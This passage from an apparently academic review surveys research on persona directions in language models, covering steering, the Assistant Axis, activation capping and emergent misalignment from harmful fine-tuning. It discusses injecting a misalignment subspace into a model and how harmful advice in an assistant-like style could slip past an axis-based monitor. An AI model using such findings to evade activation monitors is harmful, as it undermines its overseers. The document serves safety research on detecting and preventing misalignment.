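The character names make these figures hard to interpret. For each end of a scale, Geng and colleagues chose the five characters with the most extreme human ratings. If the same villain is among the five for both cruelty and arrogance, the responses used to compute both directions will include imitations of that villain, and the directions will be similar partly for that reason. Some of the structure in the human ratings would then carry over to the directions through the choice of prompts.

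To check, they repeated the extraction with the trait alone. On the 220 traits for which every kind of prompt worked, the correlation was 0.775 with both names and traits and 0.635 without names, so the shared variance fell from 60% to 40%. The lower figure is the safer estimate of what the model contributes by itself, though names may also raise the correlation because they make the model express a trait more clearly.

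In the version without names, the model had no character to play and often declined to act out harmful traits. Of 54 scales with a morally bad end, 18 produced too few usable responses at that end. The 220 traits therefore leave out some of the traits that matter most for misalignment.

In a principal component analysis of all 385 directions, the first component explained 37% of the variance, the second 22% and the third less than 10%. Scales such as knowledgeable to ignorant, precise to vague and diligent to lazy had the highest loadings on the first component, and scales such as warm to cold and kind to cruel had the highest on the second. Geng and colleagues interpreted the two as competence and warmth, which are known dimensions from research on first impressions. After they removed the first component from every direction, the correlation with human impressions was still 0.61, so competence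 alone doesn't explain the match. Warmth might explain much of what remained.

They also tested the directions on text the model had not written. They gave the model dialogue from 256 characters whose names had not appeared in the prompts, and projected the activations onto each direction. The resulting profiles correlated with human ratings at a median of 0.33. In one mismatch, Aladdin's clever talk scored as studious and disciplined, though people see him as a spontaneous joker. In such cases the projections reflected how a character speaks, which can differ from what the character is like.

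### Why the dimension counts differ

Four components are enough to describe Lu and colleagues' traits in two models, and Geng and colleagues emphasise two. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) estimated 15 to 23 dimensions. They gave three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters about 2,000 personas, three quarters from a collection of synthetic profiles and the rest literary characters. Each persona answered 40 questions adapted from personality questionnaires. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, Malik and ElSherief (2026) found 18 to 36 directions for a single persona.

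| Study | Material | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 377–463 role vectors | Components for 70% of variance | 4, 8 and 19 |
| Lu and colleagues | About 240 trait directions | Components for 70% of variance | 4, 4 and 7 |
| Geng and colleagues | 385 trait directions | Participation ratio | 5.2 |
| Geng and colleagues | 385 trait directions | Components for 90% of variance | 21 |
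| Xu and colleagues | About 2,000 personas | Intrinsic dimension | 15 to 23 |
| Malik and ElSherief | One persona at a time | Directions removed before a classifier fails | 18 to 36 |

The number of components needed depends heavily on the variance threshold. The same 385 directions need 21 components to explain 90% of the variance, but far fewer to explain 70%. Geng and colleagues' first three components explain less than 69%, so at least four are needed to reach Lu and colleagues' threshold. The two studies are therefore compatible for similar trait lists and the same rule.

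The participation ratio avoids a threshold. If λᵢ is the variance of component i, it is:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The ratio is k when k components have equal variance and the rest have none. It squares the variances, so the largest components affect it most. With two components at 37% and 22% of the variance, it cannot exceed 1 / (0.37² + 0.22²), or about 5.4, even if the other 41% were spread over a thousand dimensions. A low ratio shows that some components are large, but not that the small ones are noise. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3 on insecure code instead of secure code lowered the ratio by an average of only 0.52 percentage points, but many small dimensions could have changed without affecting it much.

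Intrinsic dimension measures something else again. One of Xu and colleagues' two estimators relies on how quickly the number of neighbours N grows with distance r from a point:

N(r) ∝ r^d

If points fill a plank 100 cm long, 10 cm wide and 1 cm thick, the first principal component accounts for about 99% of the variance, so almost any variance threshold would keep only that component. But at distances well below 1 cm, the number of neighbours grows with the cube of the distance, so the intrinsic dimension d is 3. Intrinsic dimension counts a short direction as much as a long one, provided the points are dense enough to reveal it.

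A sample of 2,000 personas is sparse in 20 dimensions. Dividing each dimension in half creates about a million cells, nearly all of which would be empty. The two estimators agreed to within two dimensions. One of them compares the spread in each direction with what noise would produce, much like parallel analysis, which is a safeguard that a share-of-variance rule lacks. But with so few points, both estimators could make similar errors.

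Xu and colleagues also argue that the personas lie on a curved surface. Principal component analysis overcounts the dimensions of such a surface. It needs two components for a circle, for example, although one number is enough to give a position on it. They tested for curvature by using distances between activations to predict which of two personas behaved more like a third. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, straight-line distance was right 62.1% of the time and distance along the estimated surface 68.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Rescaling the directions, without any curvature, raised the straight-line figure to 64.3%. The curvature therefore seems real but modest in importance, and their estimates of it use neighbourhoods of roughly 75 to 115 of the 2,000 personas, which is not very local.

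The count also depends on which personas researchers analyze. The synthetic personas differed in occupation, demographics and values, so some of the 15 to 23 dimensions may reflect what a persona talks about. A measure that counts small dimensions would also give many more than five for human personality, so the estimate by Xu and colleagues isn't comparable to the Big Five, though they point out that it is far higher.

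Malik and ElSherief's figure is the least comparable. They trained a classifier to tell whether a prompt contained a given instruction, such as one to use emoji. They then removed the direction the classifier relied on and repeated the process until no classifier could do better than chance. This counts every direction with a linear trace of the instruction, including traces of its wording, because they averaged activations over the prompt itself. A persona with 30 such directions could therefore have only one trait.

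Some of the disagreement remains even when the method is the same. In their role analysis, Lu and colleagues found 4 components for Gemma and 19 for Llama, while Xu and colleagues estimated 15 to 17 for Mistral and 20 to 23 for Llama. Llama had the highest count in every comparison, although the Llama models in the two studies differ greatly in size. The number of dimensions may therefore depend partly on the model family, in which case no single number would hold for all language models.

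### A trait, an Assistant or plain approval

The leading component matters most for monitoring because it is the most likely to recur. It has at least three possible interpretations: a trait such as competence, how much a text sounds like an AI assistant, or approval versus disapproval.

The default Assistant's position in Lu and colleagues' role analysis supports the second interpretation. Their findings from long conversations also support it, because the model's position on the Assistant Axis depended more heavily on the user's latest message than a lasting trait would. The content of that message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variance in the model's next position. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the model near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved it away.

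The axis may measure writing style more than character. Bards and ghosts speak in literary language, while consultants and reviewers write organised explanations. Lu and colleagues averaged activations over every token of a response, so a consistent difference in style would have a large effect. If this is right, a model that gave harmful advice in a consultant's clear, orderly style could appear close to its default.

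Approval explains the roles' positions less well. Angel and demon lay at a similar distance from the Assistant, even though a model playing a demon gave more harmful answers to later questions. Across roles, the correlation between position on the axis and the rate of harmful answers ranged from 0.39 to 0.52, so position explained at most about a quarter of the variation. Among the trait components, Llama's contrast between supportive and bitter traits is strongly evaluative, but Gemma's contrasts calm and methodical with traits that include whimsical and goofy, which few people would call bad.

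A model's activations probably have a general dimension of good and bad. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) applied principal component analysis to directions for 171 emotions in a base version of Gemma. The first component ran from optimistic, kind and cheerful to terrified and hysterical, and accounted for 26.7% of the variance. The second accounted for 13.4% and separated excited states from calm ones. Emotions are not traits, but a contrast between pleasant and unpleasant could easily affect the directions for both.

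Which words a model represents as good can also depend on its persona. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) projected 9,493 common words onto a good–bad axis and a liberal–conservative axis in eight models. In the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the two projections became correlated, and the sign of the correlation depended on the persona in the system prompt. A good–bad direction extracted under one persona may therefore relate differently to other concepts under another persona.

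Geng and colleagues' two components, competence and warmth, are both evaluative, since each has a good end and a bad end. General approval would lie halfway between them. Because the components are uncorrelated, a direction at 45 degrees to both has the average of their variances, 29.5%. But the other diagonal, which runs from cold and clever to warm and foolish, has the same variance. The geometry therefore gives no reason to treat approval as more basic than competence and warmth, or less. A monitor could still use a single approval axis if harmful models turn out to move along it.

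Competence and resemblance to an assistant are harder to separate. A default assistant sounds knowledgeable, precise and diligent, the same traits found at one end of Geng and colleagues' first component, so that component could be the Assistant Axis. It also resembles parts of two trait components in Lu and colleagues' models, since diligence fits the conscientious end of the first and knowledge fits the erudite end of the third.

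Nobody has shown that the leading components of the two studies, which come from different models, are the same. A simple test would be to compute the Assistant Axis in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measure its cosine similarity with each of Geng and colleagues' first two components. A value near 1 with the first component would mean that "competence" largely measures how assistant-like a response is. A moderate value with each would favour general approval as the explanation.

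### Stability across layers

Lu and colleagues ran their role analysis at every layer of the three models. At each layer, the first component looked like a contrast between Assistant and character, and its cosine with that layer's Assistant Axis was above 0.60. This shows that the leading component keeps its meaning across layers, but not that its direction stays the same, because each comparison was within a single layer.

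Geng and colleagues' trait similarities matched human impressions better than chance at every layer they tested, and the match was closest at layer 20 for each kind of prompt they used. This too compares the layers only indirectly, because two layers could each correlate at 0.6 with human impressions and still be uncorrelated with each other.

Malik and ElSherief ran the most direct test, checking whether personas kept the same order along each component at different layers. In Llama 3 8B, the average rank correlations for the first three components were 0.88, 0.89 and 0.82. In Qwen2.5 7B, they were 0.82, 0.60 and 0.59. But the test used only six personas, and random orderings of six items have an average absolute correlation of a little under 0.4, so the figures for Qwen's second and third components are weak evidence of stability. The personas, which include one that uses emoji and one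 that writes in capitals, also don't resemble traits such as cruelty or honesty.

Other results suggest that early layers are different. In *Persona Perspectives*, the persona-dependent link between politics and evaluation appeared only about halfway through the model and grew stronger afterwards. The number of dimensions can also stay constant while their content changes. Xu and colleagues found almost the same number at layers 12, 16 and 20, but distances at layers 12 to 16 predicted behaviour better than distances at layers 4 to 8 or 20 to 24.

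The direction also depends on language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compares the Assistant Axis in other languages with the English one at each layer. Similarity rises across the middle layers, but languages with little training text remain furthest from English throughout. A monitor that uses the English axis may therefore be less reliable in those languages.

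Together, these results are fairly good evidence that the leading role component persists across layers, but weak evidence for any finer structure. A stronger test would compute the loadings of a few hundred traits at each layer and report their congruence across layers. This would require no data beyond what these studies have already collected.

### Stability across models

The evidence across models is better, but it comes mainly from Lu and colleagues. Their first role component recurred in all three models with high correlations, while the second recurred only in Qwen and Llama. On the trait list, the first three components recurred to some degree in all three models, and the second and third were very similar in Qwen and Llama. Three models are too few to tell whether Gemma is an exception, in which case many models may share a few dimensions, or whether Qwen and Llama are unusually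 alike, in which case the agreement could disappear in a larger sample.

Even the first component, the direction in which roles vary most, can change between versions from the same developer. In Llama 3.1 70B, it no longer matched the contrast between the Assistant and other characters, though that contrast could still be computed as a difference of averages. A developer who automatically extracted the first component from each new release could end up monitoring something else without noticing.

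Geng and colleagues expect other models to have the same two dimensions because all of them learn from human language, but they tested only one model. The three models Lu and colleagues studied don't clearly confirm this expectation, since their components mix warmth with calmness, and knowledge with distance, in ways that vary from model to model. Both studies used only open models that were already behind the frontier when the researchers chose them. The largest had 70 billion parameters, and none used reasoning during the experiments.

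### Base and instruction-tuned versions

Lu and colleagues found that the first three role components in the base version of Gemma 2 27B had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those in the instruction-tuned version, far above chance. The default Assistant's responses also lay at one end of the base model's first component.

But the base model was given the tuned model's responses, so any direction that tracks a property of the text, such as old-fashioned vocabulary or numbered lists, would be similar in both versions. The result shows that post-training did not greatly change how Gemma represents an existing response. It does not show whether the base model would vary along the same dimensions if it generated the characters' lines itself.

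Lu and colleagues also report that the vectors for each role had cosines above 0.99 between the two versions. They probably compared the vectors before subtracting the average. If so, the high cosines are weaker evidence of similarity than they appear, because all activations at a given layer share a large component, which can push the cosine between two quite different roles close to 1.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) addresses this problem by whitening activations, which rescales them so that every direction has the same variance. After whitening, the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 still shared a component of a direction associated with misalignment. This component had a modest causal effect, smaller than the raw cosines suggested. Raw cosines probably overstate how much of the structure carries over from one version to the other.

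Directions from base models work in tuned ones. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for traits including evil, sycophancy and humour at successive points in pretraining, and directions from early on could already steer the finished instruction-tuned model. This is stronger evidence for continuity than similar components are, because steering tests how a direction affects the model's behaviour. But the study covers only a handful of traits, one at a time, and doesn't test whether the relations between them stay the same after post-training. The Gemma comparison is still the only large test of that.

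## Steering experiments: does moving one trait move the others?

Two persona directions can overlap just because the same words appear in writing about both traits. Stories about nervous people and careless people may both be full of dropped cups and missed trains, so a model's activations for the two traits could be similar even if making the model more nervous would never make it careless. Steering can test whether changing one trait changes the others. A researcher adds one trait's direction to the activations while the model writes, then measures the other traits.

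If harmful traits share one general dimension, steering a model towards cruelty should also raise deceit and hostility to humans. If there are a few dimensions, steering should raise the traits in the same group, in proportion to their loadings. If there are many loosely related features, steering should change little except cruelty.

### What overlap predicts

Suppose v and w are unit directions for two traits, with a cosine of 0.6. Steering by 5 units along v changes the projection on w to:

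(h + 5v)·w = h·w + 5 × 0.6 = h·w + 3

The reading for the second trait rises by 3 at that layer, whatever the model is writing. The model's behaviour may not change accordingly, because it depends on what later layers do with the activation. For a small push, the second trait's score changes by about 5 g·v, where the vector g points in the direction that raises the score fastest. Averaging responses gives a direction that accompanies the trait, but that direction may differ from g. Steering along v therefore barely affects the second trait if g is at right angles to v, even though v and w overlap, and it can change the trait without any overlap if g·v is large.

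In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) assume this difference does not exist. In their theory, a push δ changes a trait's score in proportion to δ·w, where w is the trait's direction, plus an error no larger than a constant times ‖δ‖². A small push along one trait's direction should therefore barely change a trait whose direction is perpendicular, but doubling the push quadruples the possible error.

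### Spillover between overlapping vectors

Many steering studies cannot test these predictions because they measure only the trait they try to change. For example, *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions* (Courtis and Hu, 2026) used sparse features to steer the Big Five traits, but its judges compared the texts only on the target trait.

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, measured some side effects. They extracted vectors from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for both poles of each Big Five trait, such as outgoing and solitary. They call the vectors approximately orthogonal, but several cosines are far from zero:

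| Pair | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Calm and dependable | 0.75 |
| Outgoing and careless | 0.64 |
| Nervous and careless | 0.60 |
| Calm and careless | −0.71 |

Feng and colleagues attribute these values to stereotypes in the training text, such as the idea that calm people are reliable. Another possibility is that the vectors share a contrast between the default Assistant and other characters. Without steering, the model already scored 96 out of 100 for calm and 94 for dependable, but only 13 for nervous and 3 for careless.

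To see whether the overlap affected behaviour, they steered with the nervous vector alone. At a coefficient of 2, the nervousness score rose from 13.0 to 96.8 and the carelessness score from 2.8 to 18.2. The rise in carelessness was 18% of the rise in nervousness, much less than the cosine between the vectors suggests. If the two vectors are about equally long, adding twice the nervous vector moves the projection on the careless direction as far as adding 1.2 times the careless vector. But the careless vector raised carelessness to 83.8 at a coefficient of 1, so most of its effect must come from the part it does not share with the nervous vector. A monitor that used the projection on the careless direction would therefore rate the model steered with the nervous vector as very careless when it was still mostly careful.

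The two vectors had opposite effects on safety. When Feng and colleagues gave the model harmful requests from a standard benchmark, it complied with 25.3% of them without steering, 29.1% with the careless vector, and 21.1% with the nervous vector. These changes are small, but given the cosine of 0.60 between the vectors, one would expect both to move the rate in the same direction.

Steering one trait can affect another without a visible change if the second is already near the end of its scale. Zeng and colleagues found that steering had its largest effects on exaggerated or undesirable styles such as hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy. In Qwen3-8B, the average gain was 21 points for 19 general traits, but only 4 points for nine traits useful in working as an agent, such as resourcefulness. The model already showed these nine traits strongly. If steering towards kindness leaves one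 of them unchanged, the two may still be connected.

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found Big Five directions in Llama 3.3 70B that overlap very little. They had the model answer a questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, then used linear regression to find the direction at each layer that best predicted each trait score. This result is compatible with the high cosines in Qwen because regression corrects for correlations in the activations. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and w is the regression direction, the difference between high and low scorers' average activations points roughly along Σw, so two regression directions can be perpendicular even when the corresponding differences in averages overlap heavily.

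These directions were better for detecting traits than for controlling them. They separated adjectives describing high and low levels of each trait, including adjectives absent from the questionnaire. When the model had to choose five of ten statements about itself, steering along extraversion changed how many sociable statements it chose. Steering had a limited effect on open-ended writing, and extra context in the prompt could easily override it. *The Steerable Self* reports a similar contrast in small Llama models, where adding activation vectors changed Big Five traits more consistently than steering with probes, which are classifiers trained to detect a trait.

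Cosines are better predictors in a narrower task. *Persona Perspectives* describes earlier work by Kozlowski and Boutyline, who steered a model along one axis of word meaning, such as soft–hard, and asked whether it associated a word more with "good" or "bad". The cosine between the steered axis and the good–bad axis strongly predicted the effect on the answer. In such tests, the steered activation leads directly to a one-word answer, so behaviour has fewer chances to depart from the geometry than in a long response.

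In *Persona Perspectives*, the relation between the political and good–bad axes changes with the character the model is playing. Even a reliable cosine may therefore apply to only one persona, and a table of spillovers measured on the default Assistant could be wrong when the model plays another character.

### Removing the overlap

If overlap between vectors caused the spillover, removing the overlap should stop it. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tested this in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* using Big Five vectors in Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B. They steered each trait up and down by the same amount, had GPT-4o-mini rate all five traits from 1 to 5, and subtracted each trait's score under downward steering from its score under upward steering. They compared the original vectors with several adjusted sets, including one that makes all five exactly perpendicular while treating them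 equally.

With the perpendicular vectors, Llama's scores changed as follows:

| Steered trait | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 1.25 | −0.38 | −2.50 | 1.88 |
| Agreeableness | 2.44 | 3.67 | 2.78 | −3.11 | 2.89 |
| Conscientiousness | −1.11 | 2.56 | 2.89 | −2.00 | 1.44 |
| Neuroticism | −1.63 | −3.13 | −2.50 | 3.25 | −1.38 |
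| Openness | 3.00 | 2.70 | 1.90 | −3.00 | 2.90 |

Steering changed the target trait by 3.1 points on average and the other traits by 2.2, about 70% as much. Steering openness affected extraversion and neuroticism slightly more than openness itself. Removing the overlap reduced each vector's largest side effect only slightly, from an average of 3.1 points to 2.9. This is evidence against the assumption that a trait's score responds only to its own direction, at least at these steering strengths.

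The adjustment also made the writing less fluent. Llama's text steered towards high openness scored about 4.4 for fluency, down from 5.0 in *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025), whose steering method the new study used. Subtracting the overlaps one vector at a time, another way of making the vectors perpendicular, did more damage because the result depends on the order of the vectors. Two of Llama's five vectors then moved their own trait in the wrong direction, and steering towards conscientiousness lowered it by 3 points.

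Steering towards one desirable trait usually raises the other desirable traits and lowers neuroticism, if openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness count as desirable and neuroticism as undesirable. With perpendicular vectors, 38 of the 40 side effects in the two models had the expected sign. The two exceptions were the effects of conscientiousness and extraversion on each other in Llama. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that steering moves the model along a broad social axis instead of a single trait.

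The side effects in the two models are much less similar than this common pattern suggests. With the signs for neuroticism reversed so that every expected effect is positive, the sizes of the 20 side effects correlate at only about 0.2 between the models. Ministral hardly responded to the neuroticism vector, and leaving out that row for a fairer comparison raises the correlation to about 0.3. These results support a shared general dimension much better than a shared arrangement of five traits.

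The scoring may have exaggerated the general dimension. In the table, every number in the openness row is a multiple of a tenth, the conscientiousness and agreeableness rows contain ninths, and the other two contain eighths. Those denominators match the number of questions about each trait in the 44-item Big Five Inventory. So the judge probably rated all five traits from answers to questions about only the steered one. An answer about sociability contains little evidence of diligence, so the judge may have relied on a general impression of the speaker, as Shweder and D'Andrade argued human raters do.

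Hunter and colleagues guarded against this problem in their scoring and found that side effects were typically about a quarter of the intended effect. They changed traits by prompting and training instead of steering, so scoring may not explain the whole difference.

### Combining vectors

If traits are represented separately, adding two vectors should produce both traits at close to full strength. Feng and colleagues found this for inventive and nervous, whose vectors are nearly perpendicular:

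| Steering | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |

The side effects were also additive. The inventive vector raised carelessness by 0.7 and the nervous vector raised it by 7.7, which predicts a score of 11.2 for the combination. The measured score was also 11.2.

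In a second test, they kept the outgoing vector at a coefficient of 1 and varied the compassionate vector from −1 to 2. At layer 20, agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. They got similar results at four neighbouring layers and concluded that the vectors are causally independent. One pair of vectors is too little evidence for that conclusion, especially since both traits were already close to the top of the scale.

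Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 traits, including evil, sycophancy and hallucination, using a coefficient of 2.5 for each vector. In 64 pairs, both traits scored at least 50, and each stayed within 20 points of the score it reached when steered alone. In 67 pairs, one trait remained strong while the other fell by more than 20 points. In the remaining 40, both fell by more than 20 points.

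All 40 failures involved two traits that the model showed weakly by default but that steering could strengthen. None involved the three traits it already showed strongly, which Zeng and colleagues describe as anchors. A simpler explanation is that a trait that scores above 70 without steering doesn't depend on its vector, so it is less likely to disappear when two vectors interfere.

Some of the failures may have come from the length of the combined steering vector rather than a conflict between traits. Two perpendicular vectors of length 2.5 add up to a vector of length 3.5, but if their cosine is 0.6, the sum has length 4.5. Steering toward two similar traits therefore disturbs the model more than steering toward two unrelated ones. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to keep the total length constant and also test random vectors of the same length, a control that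 Zeng and colleagues acknowledge they lacked.

The theory of Ma and colleagues predicts failure for a different reason. If the vectors for two traits have a negative cosine, no steering strength expresses both traits fully. If the cosine is zero or more, the traits can be expressed together, and the more the vectors overlap, the weaker the second one can be. At a cosine of 0.6, about 40% of its normal strength should be enough. The theory describes weak steering, so it fits the additive results better than the collapses under strong steering.

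Vectors can also interfere when researchers add them at different layers. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) trained Big Five classifiers on ordinary activations in Llama-3-8B and used the classifiers' weights as steering vectors. When they applied several vectors in sequence, the text became incoherent before the traits had moved much. Each vector changed the activations that reached the next layer, making them unlike those the next classifier was trained on.

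To prevent this, Hoppe and colleagues trained each new classifier on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations already steered by the earlier vectors. They could then make the model more extraverted, less agreeable and more neurotic at once. This suggests that at least part of the interference came from how they built the vectors, not from a fixed link between the traits. The test was lenient, though, because each response was limited to 20 tokens, or roughly one sentence.

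### Steering along the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues steered their three models along the Assistant Axis to find out what it controls. They chose 50 roles that the models usually play while calling themselves an AI, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked questions like "Who are you?" When steered slightly away from the Assistant, the models were more likely to take on the character's identity. Qwen mostly claimed to be human, and in one answer it claimed to be an economist born in São Paulo. Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities, and Llama took on human and nonhuman identities equally often.

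Stronger steering gave Llama and Gemma a mystical, poetic style. Lu and colleagues think this may be the average character at the far end of the axis. The result also fits the suspicion that the axis partly measures writing style, since steering along it changed both the style and the identity stated in the models' responses.

The effect of the Assistant axis on personality traits varied between models. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, used it to steer the base versions towards the Assistant, and had them complete sentences such as "I would describe myself as". Both models mentioned agreeable traits such as kindness more often. Gemma also mentioned fewer extraverted and neurotic traits, while Llama mentioned fewer traits related to openness.

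Steering along the axis also affects safety. Unsteered models gave harmful answers to 65% to 89% of 1,100 prompts, depending on the model, when instructed to play a character likely to help with a harmful request. Steering towards the Assistant lowered this rate significantly. The steered models often still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

Constant steering can also damage ordinary answers, so Lu and colleagues developed a milder method called activation capping. It intervenes only when the projection on the axis falls below a threshold τ. With v as the axis scaled to length 1, the activation becomes:

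h + max(τ − h·v, 0) v

In Qwen and Llama, capping several layers at once cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four capability benchmarks. The prompts that produced these answers worked by drawing the model into another character, and the axis measures that shift. A model that has learned to give harmful advice in the Assistant's usual voice might stay above the threshold, where capping would not affect it.

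## Misaligned fine-tunes: do they share a direction?

Steering can show how a direction affects a model's behavior, but not which directions fine-tuning shifts activations along. If misalignment has a single general dimension, fine-tuning on bad medical advice and fine-tuning on insecure code should shift activations in the same direction. Researchers can test this directly by comparing fine-tunes of the same checkpoint, because their activations share a coordinate system.

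### The convergent direction

The best-known evidence for a single dimension comes from Anna Soligo and colleagues in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They recorded activations in misaligned fine-tunes of one checkpoint and computed a difference of averages, the same calculation used to find persona directions. Later versions of the method take the difference between the average for misaligned answers and the average for aligned ones. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the directions from fine-tunes on different datasets had cosines above 0.8 in all but four layers.

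Soligo and colleagues also removed the layer-24 direction while a fine-tune was answering. This cut misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25% when they removed it at every layer, and to 4% when they removed it only at layer 24. Removing the same direction from fine-tunes made with other data and training set-ups eliminated 90% and 78% of the misalignment.

They warned against concluding that misalignment is one-dimensional, because one direction can be effective even if the full representation is more complex. A cosine of 0.8 between two directions doesn't rule out that complexity, since the 36% of squared length they don't share could contain whatever makes one fine-tune cruel and another deceitful. Removing a direction can't rule out multiple traits either. If every kind of harmful answer requires the model to stop acting as a careful assistant, blocking that step will prevent them all.

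Some of the similarity may also come from the text of the answers rather than the fine-tuning. Any version of a model represents cruel text differently from kind text, and versions of one checkpoint probably do so in much the same way. Researchers could test this by running the original model on the same answers and checking whether they produce the same direction.

In one fine-tune, the added weights changed the activations along a single line that was almost perpendicular to the shared direction (cosine 0.04). Removing the shared direction from this change lowered misalignment only from 17% to 13%. Later layers must therefore convert much of the change into movement along the shared direction.

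### A persona subspace in the original model

Soligo and colleagues computed their direction from models that were already misaligned, so they could only infer that it had mattered in the original model. Nadaf instead looked for a persona structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning, then tested whether fine-tuning used it.

Nadaf had the model generate a response under a neutral prompt, then ran that response through the model twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one describing them as carefully cautious. The response was identical both times, so any difference in its activations had to come from the description. Nadaf repeated this with 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, extreme sports and code). For each domain, the four directions that best captured the differences formed a four-dimensional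 subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space.

The overlap between two such subspaces is the average squared cosine between their best-matched directions:

overlap(U, V) = ‖UᵀV‖² / 4

Here the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and averages 4/5120, or 0.00078, for random ones. The overlaps for the six pairs of domains ranged from 0.479 to 0.545. Their mean was 0.513, which corresponds to a typical angle of about 45 degrees. Code shared the structure almost as fully as the other domains did.

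The random baseline is easy to beat, as it was for cosines between trait directions. Nadaf also built subspaces for writing style, using contrasts such as formal and casual language, and these overlapped even more across domains (0.801). Nadaf attributes this to formal language looking much the same in medicine and in code, so a high overlap does not show that a structure is about character.

A better test is whether the persona structure is really a style structure. The parts of the persona and style structures that the domains shared had an overlap of 0.182, so about 82% of the persona structure lies outside the style structure. The overlap with topic was 0.097. But an overlap of 0.182 corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.43, far above chance, and Nadaf accepts that the persona structure has a stylistic component. The persona structure also has a mean cosine of 0.565 with the Assistant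 Axis.

Every pair of descriptions contrasted recklessness with caution, so the four dimensions are the same contrast in four subjects, not four separate traits. The result shows that the model represents this contrast similarly in all four subjects, but it doesn't show how recklessness relates to cruelty or dishonesty.

Nadaf then examined three existing fine-tunes, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. After subtracting a common component, Nadaf measured how closely their activation shifts agreed. The index averaged 0.90 and ranged from 0.84 to 0.94 across 24 layers, compared with 0.11 for random weight changes of matching form. This agreement is strong, but three fine-tunes on good advice would be a more informative control than random changes, because Hunter and colleagues found that even fine-tunes for ordinary traits shift activations in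 a partly shared direction.

Training in one domain also affected another. Nadaf measured how much training raised the log-probability of a misaligned answer relative to an aligned one. Training on financial advice raised it by 51 on medical questions, while training on medical advice raised it by only 11 on financial questions. A single shared dimension could explain why training in each domain affected the other, but the difference in size suggests that something else also matters.

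### Removing and adding the subspace

To test whether the subspace causes misalignment, Nadaf removed it from the activations throughout fine-tuning. Each activation h becomes h − UUᵀh, where U spans the subspace, so the model cannot use those directions while it learns. In separate tests, Nadaf removed the subspace only while an already fine-tuned model was answering, and added it to the original model.

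| Intervention | Persona subspace | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Removed throughout fine-tuning | Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Removed from a finished fine-tune | 36% of the misalignment disappeared | Misalignment rose by 1.6% |
| Added to the original model | Misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 45.4% | No misalignment |

The injection effect grew with the dose, from 0.3% to 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, and at least 98% of the answers stayed coherent. At the highest of these doses, the original model was more misaligned than the fine-tune on seven of eight standard questions. When Nadaf removed only the part of the subspace perpendicular to the Assistant Axis during training, misalignment still fell to zero, so the subspace's overlap with the axis does not explain the result.

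Removal during training also stopped the model from giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, and the share of answers showing the trained behaviour fell from 90.2% to zero. Nadaf points out that recklessness in one subject may be part of the same disposition as broader recklessness. The intervention may therefore have prevented the model from learning to be reckless at all, instead of confining recklessness to one subject. Nadaf did not test general abilities after this intervention, so it is unclear whether the model lost anything else.

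The random control had the same number of dimensions as the persona subspace, but it was not matched for how much of the model's normal activation those dimensions carry. A persona subspace probably carries much more than a random one, so removing it disturbs the model more. Nadaf did not run a control matched for activation, and each random condition used a single random draw.

The weaker effect on a finished fine-tune may mean that fine-tuning adds something the original subspace doesn't contain. Nadaf removed about a third of the misalignment with a subspace found in advance, whereas Soligo and colleagues removed nearly all of it with a direction computed from a misaligned model. But Nadaf intervened at three layers and Soligo and colleagues at every layer, which could also explain the gap.

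Pushing against a direction during training can have a different effect from blocking it. According to Nadaf, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* found that steering a 7B model away from the persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, while a random vector of the same length lowered it. The proposed explanation is that the model learns a stronger shift toward the persona to compensate for the push, and this shift remains when the push is removed.

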